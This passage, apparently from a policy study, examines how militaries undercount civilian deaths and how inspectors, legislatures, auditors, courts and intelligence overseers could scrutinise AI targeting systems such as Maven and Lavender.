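Most remedies for a wrongful strike depend on the military first accepting that it harmed someone. Outsiders can check how often it does so by comparing official casualty figures with independent counts. The most extensive data come from the American-led air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Nobody collected these data to study algorithms, but a death that began with a software error has to be reported through the same system as any other.

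### How many deaths did the coalition miss?

*Combined Joint Task Force* (2020), a casualty report from the coalition's headquarters, CJTF-OIR, lists 34,826 strikes between August 2014 and April 2020 and at least 1,377 civilians killed. The coalition has since admitted to 1,437 deaths. Airwars, a London-based organisation that tracks civilian harm from air strikes, puts the minimum at 8,198, nearly six times as many.

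Airwars relies mainly on local news, social media and other groups' reports. It grades an event as "fair" if at least two credible sources report it, no source contests it, and the coalition has confirmed strikes in the area. For 2017, Airwars listed 674 fair events and another 157 that the coalition had accepted, so the coalition had accepted about 19% of the combined total. For 2018, the coalition had accepted 11 of 128, or 9%.

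These counts also have weaknesses. Airwars staff usually don't visit the site, and a neighbour's post may not show whether a dead man was a fighter. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre acknowledges in *US Military Report on Civilian Casualties Fails to Address Syrian Concerns* that outside groups struggle with duplicate names and places they can't reach. But the gap between Airwars' count and the coalition's is too large for such errors to explain easily. If half the deaths in Airwars' minimum estimate were mistakes, the coalition would still have admitted to only about 35% of the rest.

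*The Uncounted*, a *New York Times Magazine* investigation published in November 2017, found an even wider gap. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq and found that one coalition strike in five had killed a civilian. The coalition's own figures implied one in 157, a rate 31 times lower. Khan and Gopal chose areas that Islamic State had recently lost, so their rate may not hold for the whole war. But they avoided a bias in Airwars' work by looking for strikes first and then asking who had died, so they could also find strikes that harmed nobody.

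A later *New York Times* investigation examined the military's own assessment files. Its reporters visited more than 100 casualty sites in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. They found hundreds of uncounted deaths, and the paper reported that officials had dismissed many allegations "with scant evaluation".

### Why did officials reject so many reports?

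In April 2018 the coalition finished assessing 159 reports of civilian harm, according to CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East. It judged five credible, 149 not credible and five duplicates. Some of the 149 were surely wrong about the date, the place or the air force responsible. The count alone doesn't show how many, and the command gave little explanation when it rejected a claim.

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered a review of civilian casualties in December 2017. A study group at the National Defense University examined American air and artillery strikes from 2015 to 2017, and the Pentagon released a redacted version in February 2019. The legal website Just Security highlights the finding that military standards for verifying outside reports varied and that some "may be construed as restrictive". The group recommended checking each report against strikes over a wider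 area and a longer period, and adding a "disputed" category for uncertain cases.

The study group did not try to explain the gap between official and outside counts. It found that the military's procedure for identifying targets had not meaningfully increased civilian casualties, though two members dissented. The finding relied partly on interviews with military staff, who, the dissenters pointed out, would not know about misidentifications that nobody had discovered. According to a passage in the review itself, quoted by the Nuhanovic Foundation, it is reasonable to expect "systematic undercounting of misidentification". For targeting software, this is the most important weakness in self-monitoring, because nobody has a reason to investigate the death of a man recorded as a fighter.

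Military officials object that outside groups lack access to their intelligence. In March 2019 Amnesty International reported that five American strikes in Somalia had killed at least 14 civilians. US Africa Command replied that its "intelligence methods not available to non-military organizations" showed no civilian casualties from any of its strikes. Sixteen days later its commander admitted that an April 2018 strike had killed two civilians, blaming a "reporting error", as Mother Jones' *When It Comes to Counting Dead Civilians* (2019) recounts. The admission did not confirm Amnesty's five cases, but it showed that the command had been too confident in its own records. When The Intercept (2020) obtained internal documents, the command still accepted only those two casualties from more than a decade of operations, though in the first half of 2019 alone its staff had tracked seven reports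 of attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians.

Militaries may have evidence that outside investigators lack. A drone crew may have watched a man fire a mortar an hour before he died, and his relatives may not mention it. Dawn's *US military releases civilian casualty figures for 2018* reports that the Pentagon has also attributed its disagreement with UN casualty figures for Afghanistan to different methodologies. But officials who have better evidence can usually release a summary of it. They can also visit the sites of strikes. In The World's *Pentagon's civilian death count was off by a factor of 10* (2019), an investigator of the Raqqa bombing said that the coalition did not visit sites and in effect waited for others to do the work.

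The pattern of admissions supports that complaint. Over the year to May 2020 the coalition conceded 21 more cases from 2017, 18 of which (86%) had come from Airwars, according to Common Dreams (2020). Over the same period it rejected every allegation that Airwars had referred for 2018 and 2019. Either Airwars' work had suddenly become much less reliable or the coalition had changed how it treated outside reports, and Airwars' director suspected the second. Because the coalition relied so heavily on Airwars for these admissions, an estimate based on the overlap between their two lists would make the coalition's record look better than it was.

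A shortage of staff may explain some of the failures. Human Rights First's *Pentagon Civilian Casualties Report Contains Glaring Gaps* (2018) noted that 450 reports from 2017 were still waiting for assessment in May 2018. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, which Congress ordered and the research organisation RAND published in January 2022, concluded that the department was not adequately organised, trained or equipped to meet its responsibilities for civilian harm.

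### How did the United States build a better system, and then cut it?

The Pentagon issued a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in August 2022, with 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by the end of September 2025. It drew on nine earlier studies, including work by RAND, and adopted 61 of their 68 recommendations. If it had worked, it would have fixed many of the faults described above by giving commands trained assessors, common procedures and a shared database of incidents. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress required by law, would have helped them learn from mistakes.

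The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) evaluated the plan and found that, by February 2025, the Pentagon had a department-wide policy and most commands had set up cells to assess civilian harm. The inspectors judged six or seven of the plan's 11 objectives mostly complete (they give both figures) and the others partly complete.

The programme already had problems before the cuts, and the Pentagon was not monitoring it very well. Fourteen parts of the department reported trouble hiring qualified people. The senior steering committee did not settle which office was responsible for each action until December 2024, and it tracked progress through a tool in which offices reported their own progress. An official admitted that the tool's data were incomplete and inaccurate. Early users of the database found it unusable, and few of the assessment cells had ever practised.

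In February 2025 the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed eliminating or shrinking the centre. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced no decision by April 2026, but offices began dismantling the programme anyway. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reported the centre's staffing from an unreleased Pentagon document. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) gave figures for the command that runs the war in Iran.

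| Part of the programme | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of the Civilian Protection Center | 40 | 9 |
| Central Command's civilian-harm team | 10 | 1 |
| Steering committee | Seven meetings in two years | No meetings from January to September 2025 |
| Incident database | Due in October 2025 | Army stopped paying for it |
| Objectives fully met | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 |

The inspectors warned that the Pentagon might no longer comply with its own policy on civilian casualties, which federal law requires it to have. They recommended a plan to ensure compliance. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, saw no need for one, arguing that the department was obeying the law because it had named a responsible official and the centre still had full-time staff. The inspectors disagreed because the law also gives the official and the centre specific work to do. The Joint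 Staff maintained that the department was meeting its legal duties. It disputed several findings but, according to the inspectors, supplied no new evidence. Both the inspectors' recommendations remained unresolved in May 2026.

Army Times (2026) reported that Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now." The military's most senior commanders had not asked for the cuts to the civilian protection programme. When Hegseth polled them in 2025, they all said to keep it (Rose and Allam, 2026, *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*). By August 2026 the Pentagon was considering partly restoring the programme.

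The inspector general's evaluation is itself a test of internal oversight. The inspector general's staff started the work on their own initiative and published findings that embarrassed the department. But officials refused to let the staff watch a steering committee meeting or open the tracking tool, and the staff could not force the department to accept their advice. The president had dismissed the previous inspector general during the evaluation, and Just Security reports doubts about the successor's political independence. The centre's former head of harm assessments, who knew the programme well but had lost their job in the cuts, told The Intercept (2026) that the report was a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

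The centre has also developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments, according to Turse. The appeal is obvious, since the centre has nine people to do the work of 40. But the tool is itself decision support, and an assessor with a long queue may accept its finding that a report isn't credible as readily as an analyst accepts a suggested target.

### What did the reduced system find?

In August 2026 the Pentagon acknowledged 153 civilian deaths in its annual report to Congress on civilian casualties, which covered 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). The count excludes people killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. All 153 died in three incidents during a seven-week campaign in Yemen, including 80 killed in strikes on a port and 68 in a strike on a detention centre. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts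 killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) notes that these are among the largest tolls the United States has ever acknowledged.

Airwars counted at least 224 civilians killed in Yemen in at least 30 incidents. The Pentagon accepted about 68% of the deaths but only a tenth of the incidents. In the incidents it accepted, its death counts were close to those of Airwars. It counted 80 dead at the port, where Airwars counted at least 84, and five dead in another strike, where Airwars counted three or four. The two disagreed mostly about which incidents happened rather than how many people died in each. Most of the incidents the Pentagon did not accept were small.

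Airwars had referred all three accepted incidents to the military. This fits the record from Iraq and Syria, where internal monitoring worked best when someone outside the military had already supplied a date, a place and a list of names. The referrals don't prove that officials rely entirely on outsiders, since they would probably have heard about 80 deaths at a port anyway. The law behind the annual report requires officials to consider credible information from non-governmental sources.

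The US military publishes far more than most militaries. Its failures are unusually visible partly because Congress requires it to report. A lack of recorded errors should not count in favor of a country that publishes no figures.

A faulty targeting program would mostly cause small incidents. A program that wrongly marks men as fighters is more likely to kill one man, and perhaps his family, in each of hundreds of places than to destroy a port. The records from Yemen suggest that the military would miss most of those deaths.

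### Lavender and Gospel

Israeli officers measured the error rate of a targeting program, according to the best-known account, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. The Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published it in April 2024. It drew on interviews with six intelligence officers and described the program, Lavender, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. Early in the war, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were correct. The army then approved the list for wide use.

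If the error rate was 10% across the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not members of an armed group. That rate is much lower than the 52% in the earlier worked example of a ministry's program, but officers reportedly used this list for attacks. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, which isn't enough time to find the errors. At that speed, one person could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days.

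The reported 10% error rate could be too low or too high. If the staff who checked the sample relied on the same intelligence as the program, they would have repeated some of its mistakes. The rate may also have changed as the army went further down the list to people with weaker links to armed groups. Abraham did not publish the sample or the checking procedure, and his sources were anonymous. No comparable error rate or review time appears to be public for Gospel, the program that proposes buildings as targets.

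The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently examine each target to confirm that an attack would be lawful. The two accounts could both be partly true, because a database can rank people and officers can ignore a rule requiring independent examination. The army has not released any decision logs that could settle the matter.

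Allegations of unlawful attacks go to the General Staff's Fact-Finding Assessment Mechanism, which the Israeli army created in 2014. Officers from outside the chain of command involved in the incident collect the facts for the Military Advocate General, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. The mechanism can work quickly. After Israeli drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in April 2024, the army dismissed two officers within days. But the Military Advocate General's staff also advise the army on the law of targeting, so they may judge attacks that followed their own advice.

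The mechanism also examines incidents one at a time, while the allegations about Lavender concern a policy. An investigator could review 100 strikes, find that the officer followed the approved procedure in each, and never ask whether anyone should have approved a procedure with a 10% error rate and a 20-second check. The mechanism does not seem to have published any finding on Lavender.

### Did Project Maven make American strikes more dangerous?

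Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) compares American strikes in Somalia before and after the military introduced Maven's image-recognition software there in December 2017. The Intercept published the analysis with Airwars, whose records supplied the figures. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises them. Deaths per strike are calculated by dividing total deaths by total strikes.

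| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | Over 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, but the number of strikes rose by a factor of 2.4. If strikes had remained as deadly as before, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore reflect the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike.

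The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but the rise could be chance. With numbers this small, a difference at least that large would appear roughly a quarter of the time even if the true risk had not changed.

The rules of the campaign also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The new rules loosened that standard and let more junior officers approve strikes. Because these changes came nine months before Maven, the "before" period includes strikes under both the strict and the loose rules, while the "after" period includes only strikes under the loose ones. That difference alone could produce the pattern in the table.

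The comparison is also harder because the record-keeper changed during the later period. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. The same page gives Airwars' better-supported estimate of 91 to 167 civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007. The minimum of 104 for just four years is above the low end of that range, so the comparison probably includes allegations with weaker evidence.

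The design therefore can't show that Maven caused the increase, and Shabibi doesn't claim that it did, only that nothing in the data supports the claim that AI made strikes more accurate or reduced harm. That is fair, but the data also don't show that the software failed to help. If looser rules raised the risk by more than better detection lowered it, the table would look the same. A stronger study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar ones that didn't, under the same rules and in the same months. The number of strikes that used Maven remains classified, according to *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars version of Shabibi's article.

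The same article describes a strike more directly linked to Maven. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man called Barakat lost an arm, and his two friends died. He said they had all been driving home from work at an olive press. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

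If that account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake came afterwards, when people decided that a vehicle near the raid was a threat. The detection would pass an accuracy test, even though Barakat's friends might have lived if Maven had missed them. Monitors can find this kind of harm only by tracing what happened between a correct detection and the strike.

### The school in Minab

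On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them children under 12 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). Other reports give death tolls from over 150 to over 170.

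The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Amnesty International found from satellite images that the building had been inside the base until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. An old map or target file could therefore still have listed it as military about ten years after it stopped being part of the base.

Software's role is less clear. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Maven Smart System helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is one every 86 seconds, although planners had probably prepared many of the targets beforehand. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, which supplies Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated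 Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026).

These explanations would call for different remedies. If the target file was out of date, analysts working on paper could have made the same mistake, and the remedy is to recheck old entries against new images. If someone raised a warning and others ignored it, it was a failure of command. Software would be more directly to blame if it had put the building on the list, hidden the age of the information or sped up the work beyond what analysts could check. More than one explanation could be true. Investigators could tell them apart with the date of the last image anyone examined, the history of the target's entry and a log of who approved it.

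Democracy Now! (2026) reported that at the end of March the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a part in the strike. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Officials told Turse that the Civilian Protection Center was not allowed to investigate the strike. According to The Intercept, the commander of the war said in May that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The military had stopped paying for the database that could have helped it check those reports.

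The inspectors general of three government departments and agencies have begun quarterly reports on the war. The first, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), has sections on American casualties, spent munitions and damaged embassies, but none on Iranian civilians. Congress won't learn whether the Pentagon counts the dead at Minab until the annual report on 2026.

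### Which strikes used AI?

In March 2026, Airwars and The Independent asked the US military whether a strike that had killed a civilian relied on AI. A spokesperson replied that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). This appears to conflict with the claim that the number of AI-assisted strikes is classified, because a military can only classify a number it has. If the spokesperson was right, the lack of records is a more serious problem than the secrecy, since even an inspector with full clearance could not trace a death back to an AI recommendation.

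Better logs would help, but the undercount would still limit what investigators could learn from them. Suppose strikes harm civilians in 300 incidents, software contributes to 30 of those, and the military acknowledges 60 of the 300. If software-related incidents are as easy to detect as the others, investigators would expect to find only six among the 60. They would find even fewer if the main error is misidentification. Six cases might be enough to expose a particular fault, but they would be little help in judging whether the software made strikes safer or more dangerous overall.

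Without these records, a military also can't prove that its software saves lives. Palantir's spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". That may be true, and the Pentagon could test the claim if it recorded which strikes used Maven.

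## Which outside bodies can look in, and what can they do?

In June 2026, three months after the US military told Airwars it couldn't know which strikes had used AI, the Pentagon's chief AI officer signed a sworn declaration for a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Wilbanks and Chappell, the officer stated that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had contributed to work in the Maven Smart System that helped deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". That figure doesn't show which strikes depended on the software, but the declaration disclosed far more than the military had told Airwars.

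How much an outside body can learn depends on its access to secret information, its technical skill and its power to compel answers. Whether it can protect anyone depends on its power to stop a system. In the shopkeeper's case, nearly all the records investigators need would be secret.

### Inspectors general

The Pentagon's inspector general has the strongest legal claim to such records. The office is part of the department, but the president nominates its head and the Senate confirms the choice. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives the office access to whatever personnel and materials it considers necessary. The office can also subpoena documents from a vendor and testimony from witnesses outside the government.

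The memo announcing the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) lists a February 2026 evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was integrating Maven. In May the office began evaluating the targeting cycle at Southern Command, which runs the strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to the office's *Project Announcements* (2026). The Maven evaluation is classified, so the public can't tell whether the inspectors measured the software's error rate or only reviewed how the agency managed the project.

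Despite the right of access, the defence secretary can block an audit, investigation or subpoena that needs information about sensitive operational plans or intelligence matters, if the secretary decides that national security requires it. Congress must then receive an explanation. This exception could matter a great deal for targeting software. Officials can also resist less formally, as when they kept inspectors out of a steering committee meeting during the civilian-harm evaluation. Even when the inspectors get everything they ask for, they can only recommend that the military stop using a system.

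The law gives inspectors general weak protection against dismissal. A president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing one. On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's Robert Storch, without doing either. Eight sued, and that September a federal judge found that the dismissals had broken the law. But the judge declined to reinstate them, because Trump could give the notice and dismiss them again a month later.

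The office kept investigating after the dismissals. Its acting head, Steven Stebbins, agreed to review Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to discuss air strikes on Yemen. Good Morning America reported that the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee and its senior Democrat had both requested the review. A Pentagon spokesman attacked the office, and Hegseth declined to be interviewed. The inspectors still published a critical report in December 2025, and their evaluation of the civilian protection programme followed in May 2026. The dismissals may have had more effect on the office's choice of investigations, which outsiders can't observe.

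Hegseth has also tried to change how the office handles complaints. In a speech to senior officers in September 2025, he promised "no more anonymous complaints". In a letter that November, House Oversight Democrats (2025) asked for documents about the overhaul and quoted experts who called it "a coordinated assault on oversight". An analyst who knows that a targeting program is unreliable may be the inspectors' best source, but is less likely to speak up if the complaint can't be anonymous.

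In September 2026, three senators asked inspectors general to investigate AI targeting. Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons are the senior Democrats on the panels for intelligence, military policy and military spending. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they wanted inspectors to have unrestricted access to the records of two reported failures. These were the strike on the school in Minab and an interdiction mission that the military called off after Special Operations Command Pacific had reportedly distributed false AI-generated intelligence. The senators also wanted to know whether other serious failures had gone undisclosed. Their letter relied on press reports, although they may know more than they can write in public.

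### What can a legislature find out?

Congress, unlike inspectors general, can end a programme by refusing to fund it. In 2003 it cut off money for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search huge collections of personal data for signs of terrorism, but some of the research continued in secret at the National Security Agency. Cutting funding therefore works only if legislators can track software that moves to another office under another name.

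Congress can also withhold smaller sums to obtain information. The 2026 defence act held back a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until the Pentagon supplied, among other things, unedited video of the boat strikes. The Senate's draft for 2027 uses the same method to obtain reports on software purchasing (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). Congress could also withhold travel money until it receives the error rates of a targeting program, but legislators would first have to know that those figures existed.

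The Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees, without being asked, within 48 hours of certain "sensitive military operations", mainly lethal or capture missions outside a declared theatre of active armed conflict. The law doesn't require it to disclose whether software proposed the target, so a committee could receive every notice on time and still know nothing about the software involved.

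According to Carnegie Mellon University, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks has suggested that Congress could build on its rules for covert action, which require the president to approve an action in writing and inform the intelligence committees. A similar rule for targeting might require notice the first time the military uses a new kind of AI to nominate people for attack. Deeks expects it to be easier to agree on procedures than on what the military may do. She also worries that opaque software, in addition to secrecy, now allows the government to avoid explaining a decision.

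Early in the Iran war, the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee did not know how the military was using AI there, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. Hearings gave legislators a chance to ask. Senator Mark Kelly asked a general whether AI was helping to choose targets in Iran and what part people played before a strike, according to his office's *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Presses on AI-Enabled Drone Strikes and Human Oversight*. At another hearing, Hegseth told senators, "AI is not making lethal decisions," CNN reported. That could be true of software that only advises, but it doesn't show how often officers rejected the advice or how long they spent on it.

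On 2 November 2026, eight months after the war began, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, were still setting out what Congress should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Legislators' own letters show how basic the gaps are:

- In March, Democratic lawmakers asked whether Maven had identified the Minab school as a target and, if so, whether a person had checked it, according to Common Dreams.
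- In June, a letter from the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire caused by the recommendations of decision-support systems. It also asked which civilian-harm staff, if any, were working on the risks of such systems.
- In July, members of Congress sent the Pentagon 20 questions about its civilian protection work, including current staffing and why it had not cooperated with the inspector general, as ProPublica reported.

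Gallego's letter set a two-week deadline. About a week after it was sent, Gallego told NOTUS that no reply had come. If legislators asked for numbers, such as how many nominations analysts had rejected in the past month and the median time they spent on each, officials would find it harder to answer in generalities. A refusal to supply the numbers, or an admission that nobody collects them, would also be informative.

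Recipients don't have to answer a letter. Committees can issue subpoenas, but the majority party controls the committees, and all these letters came from the minority. Germany gives its opposition more power. The Bundestag's defence committee can act as a committee of inquiry, and must do so if a quarter of its members demand it. It used these powers after a German colonel ordered an air strike in September 2009 on two fuel tankers near Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing about 100 people, many of them civilians. The committee questioned the colonel and ministers, but the parties disagreed about the conclusions. The Bundestag must also approve armed deployments abroad, so it can attach conditions before a mission begins.

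Congress lacks technical skill as well as information. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and few members have staff who could interpret a test report, even with clearance to read it. The 2027 drafts would make more information available. Section 1647 of the Senate's version would set up a repository of failures involving autonomous weapons and other military AI. But Wilbanks and Chappell point out that few of the Senate proposals require anyone to report civilian harm, and that none covers investigations after strikes to which AI contributed.

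A Senate bill from Coons and Reed would give Congress a say before a system enters use. It would exempt some weapons from legal and review requirements if the defence secretary found them safer and more reliable than the alternatives, people supervised them continuously, and Congress was notified of their intended use and did not object. Objecting would be much harder than it sounds, because since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling Congress can normally overturn an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto.

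### National auditors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, and its head is better protected from dismissal than an inspector general. The head serves a single 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president, and only Congress can start the removal process. A committee can order GAO to examine a problem, as the Senate Armed Services Committee did after Hegseth cut the Pentagon's testing office. GAO briefed the defence committees on its early findings in May 2026 and published its report at the end of June.

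GAO can sue an agency that withholds records, except for some records about foreign intelligence. That exception could cover much of the data behind a target nomination. GAO has some of the skills needed to audit these algorithms. It has a science and technology team, and in 2021 it published a framework for auditing AI that covers governance, data, performance and monitoring.

Its public reports on military AI have mostly examined management, including the unfilled posts in the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, as Oliverio reported. Understaffing is a warning sign, but it doesn't show whether the software is accurate.

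In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine civilian algorithms that government bodies were using, including a police program that predicted where crimes would happen. Six failed to meet its basic requirements on matters such as bias, privacy and control over outside suppliers. None was for military targeting, but the audit shows that a national auditor can examine a working algorithm and publish what it finds.

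An audit of targeting software could be fairly small. Suppose GAO randomly sampled 300 of the 2,000 targets in the xAI declaration and spent ten hours on each. Two auditors could finish the 3,000 hours of work in about nine months. If they found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 20 of the 2,000 targets were wrong. The hard part would be obtaining the original intelligence and independent evidence of who or what was at each place.

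The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, warns that the Pentagon may lack the data it needs to monitor these systems because many of them are proprietary. GAO can't use its legal rights against the Pentagon to get information that a vendor never gave the Pentagon.

### Why do judges stay out?

Courts have most of the powers the other bodies lack. A judge can examine secret evidence in private, punish people who defy an order and forbid the government to use a program. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a system that combined government records to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. The court held that SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because the government had disclosed too little about the risk model for anyone to check it.

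American judges rarely reach the merits of military cases. In a case over a bombed Sudanese factory, the court treated the decision to attack as a political question for the president and Congress. Two other doctrines can end a case before anyone examines the software. A claimant must have standing, meaning an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence, and a judge may dismiss the case if it can't continue without that evidence.

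Two journalists encountered both doctrines when they sued in 2017, alleging that the United States had put them on a list of people to kill. Ahmad Zaidan had worked for Al Jazeera in Pakistan and interviewed Osama bin Laden. Leaked National Security Agency slides showed that a program called SKYNET, which analysed phone and travel records, had flagged him as a suspected member of al-Qaeda. Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American working in Syria, said he had narrowly escaped five air strikes in 2016.

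The judge dismissed Zaidan's claim in 2018, finding that a flag in a database did not plausibly show that Zaidan was on a kill list. Kareem's claim survived another year, until the government invoked the state secrets privilege. In 2021 an appeals court ruled that Kareem lacked standing anyway, because the complaint did not plausibly show that the United States had carried out the strikes or aimed them at Kareem. Both men had to show that they had a case before they could obtain the secret records they needed to prove it.

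Courts have good reasons for some restraint, since judges aren't trained to weigh military advantage and a public hearing could reveal how an army finds its enemies. But judges often assume that someone else will do the checking. In 2017 an appeals court refused to hear a suit over a drone strike in Yemen that had killed a cleric and a policeman. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed with the result but wrote separately that congressional oversight was "a joke—and a bad one at that".

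In a 2006 case on targeted killing, Israel's Supreme Court rejected the argument that courts should not rule on the subject. It held that the army must have well-founded information about each target and verify it thoroughly. It also required an independent investigation after each strike into whether the target had been correctly identified. These conditions fit targeting software well, but they also show the limits of a ruling on principles. The court left the state to arrange the investigations, and nearly two decades later officers were reportedly approving names from Lavender in 20 seconds.

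American courts have been more useful for obtaining documents. *The New York Times* sued under the Freedom of Information Act to get more than 1,300 of the military's own civilian casualty assessments, which supported its later investigation of the air war. The government can still withhold properly classified information, and judges usually accept its assessment of the danger of releasing it. A family could use the same law to seek the file on a strike, but wouldn't get the program's code or its current settings.

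### Overseers of secret intelligence

Several countries have permanent bodies that review the work of their intelligence services. Staff at these bodies have security clearance and can often search the services' own systems, which gives them access that most other outsiders lack. Much of the data in targeting software comes from intelligence services, so these bodies could in principle examine that data.

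The Dutch overseer, the CTIVD, reviews both the civilian and the military intelligence service. It can review the information behind an attack, as it did in a 2016 report on the military service's contribution to targeting, but not the commander's decision to attack. In 2022 it found that Dutch law provided too few safeguards for tools that automatically search huge collections of online data. Its complaints department can order a service to end an investigation or destroy data, but this power covers only intelligence work, not weapons.

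Norway's EOS Committee has seven members chosen by parliament. It can inspect the archives and premises of the military intelligence service, but it can only criticise, and the service can restrict its access to particularly sensitive information, such as sources' identities. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency has a wider remit. It can examine any department's national security or intelligence activities, including those of the armed forces, and see almost everything except cabinet secrets. A targeting program built on intelligence could plausibly fall within that remit. The agency makes recommendations, which ministers can reject.

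In Britain, senior judges working under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner must approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants, including those for military intelligence. A panel of technical experts advises them. The judges could refuse a warrant for data that a targeting program needs, but they have no authority over any strike that follows.

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee ran into the same limit when it investigated a 2015 drone strike in Syria that killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State. The committee examined the intelligence about the threat Khan posed, but the military operation was outside its remit. The government also refused to show it important papers that had gone to ministers. In its 2017 report, the committee accepted that Khan was a serious threat but complained that without those papers it could not judge how ministers had reached their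 decision.

None of these overseers appears to have published an assessment of a targeting algorithm. One reason may be that a program can extend beyond an overseer's remit. An intelligence agency might supply phone records to an army unit that runs the model, so the agency's overseer could check whether the agency had collected the records lawfully but never see the list of names the model produced from them. A legislature could fix this by giving the overseer access to the military systems that use the agency's data.

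### International inquiries

The United Nations Human Rights Council can set up a commission of inquiry without the consent of the state under investigation, but the commission needs that consent to enter the country, question its officers or see its files. Israel has refused to cooperate with the commission that the council created in 2021 to investigate violations in Israel and the Palestinian territories. Such commissions rely on witnesses, satellite images and video, which can show what a bomb hit but seldom how the military chose the target.

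In November 2024 a separate UN committee, which monitors Israeli practices in the occupied territories, reported serious concern about the army's use of AI in targeting and the limited human oversight of it. The committee had no decision logs, so on this point its report mainly gave official attention to press accounts and added little new evidence. A UN report can still lead other governments to ask questions or reconsider arms sales.

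The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission looks better suited to the task. Article 90 of Additional Protocol I created it to investigate alleged serious violations of humanitarian law. It has 15 independent members and can bring in technical experts. More than 70 states have accepted its authority in advance, which allows it to investigate allegations between those states. In all other cases, the parties must agree to each inquiry. The commission keeps its findings confidential unless all the parties ask it to publish them.

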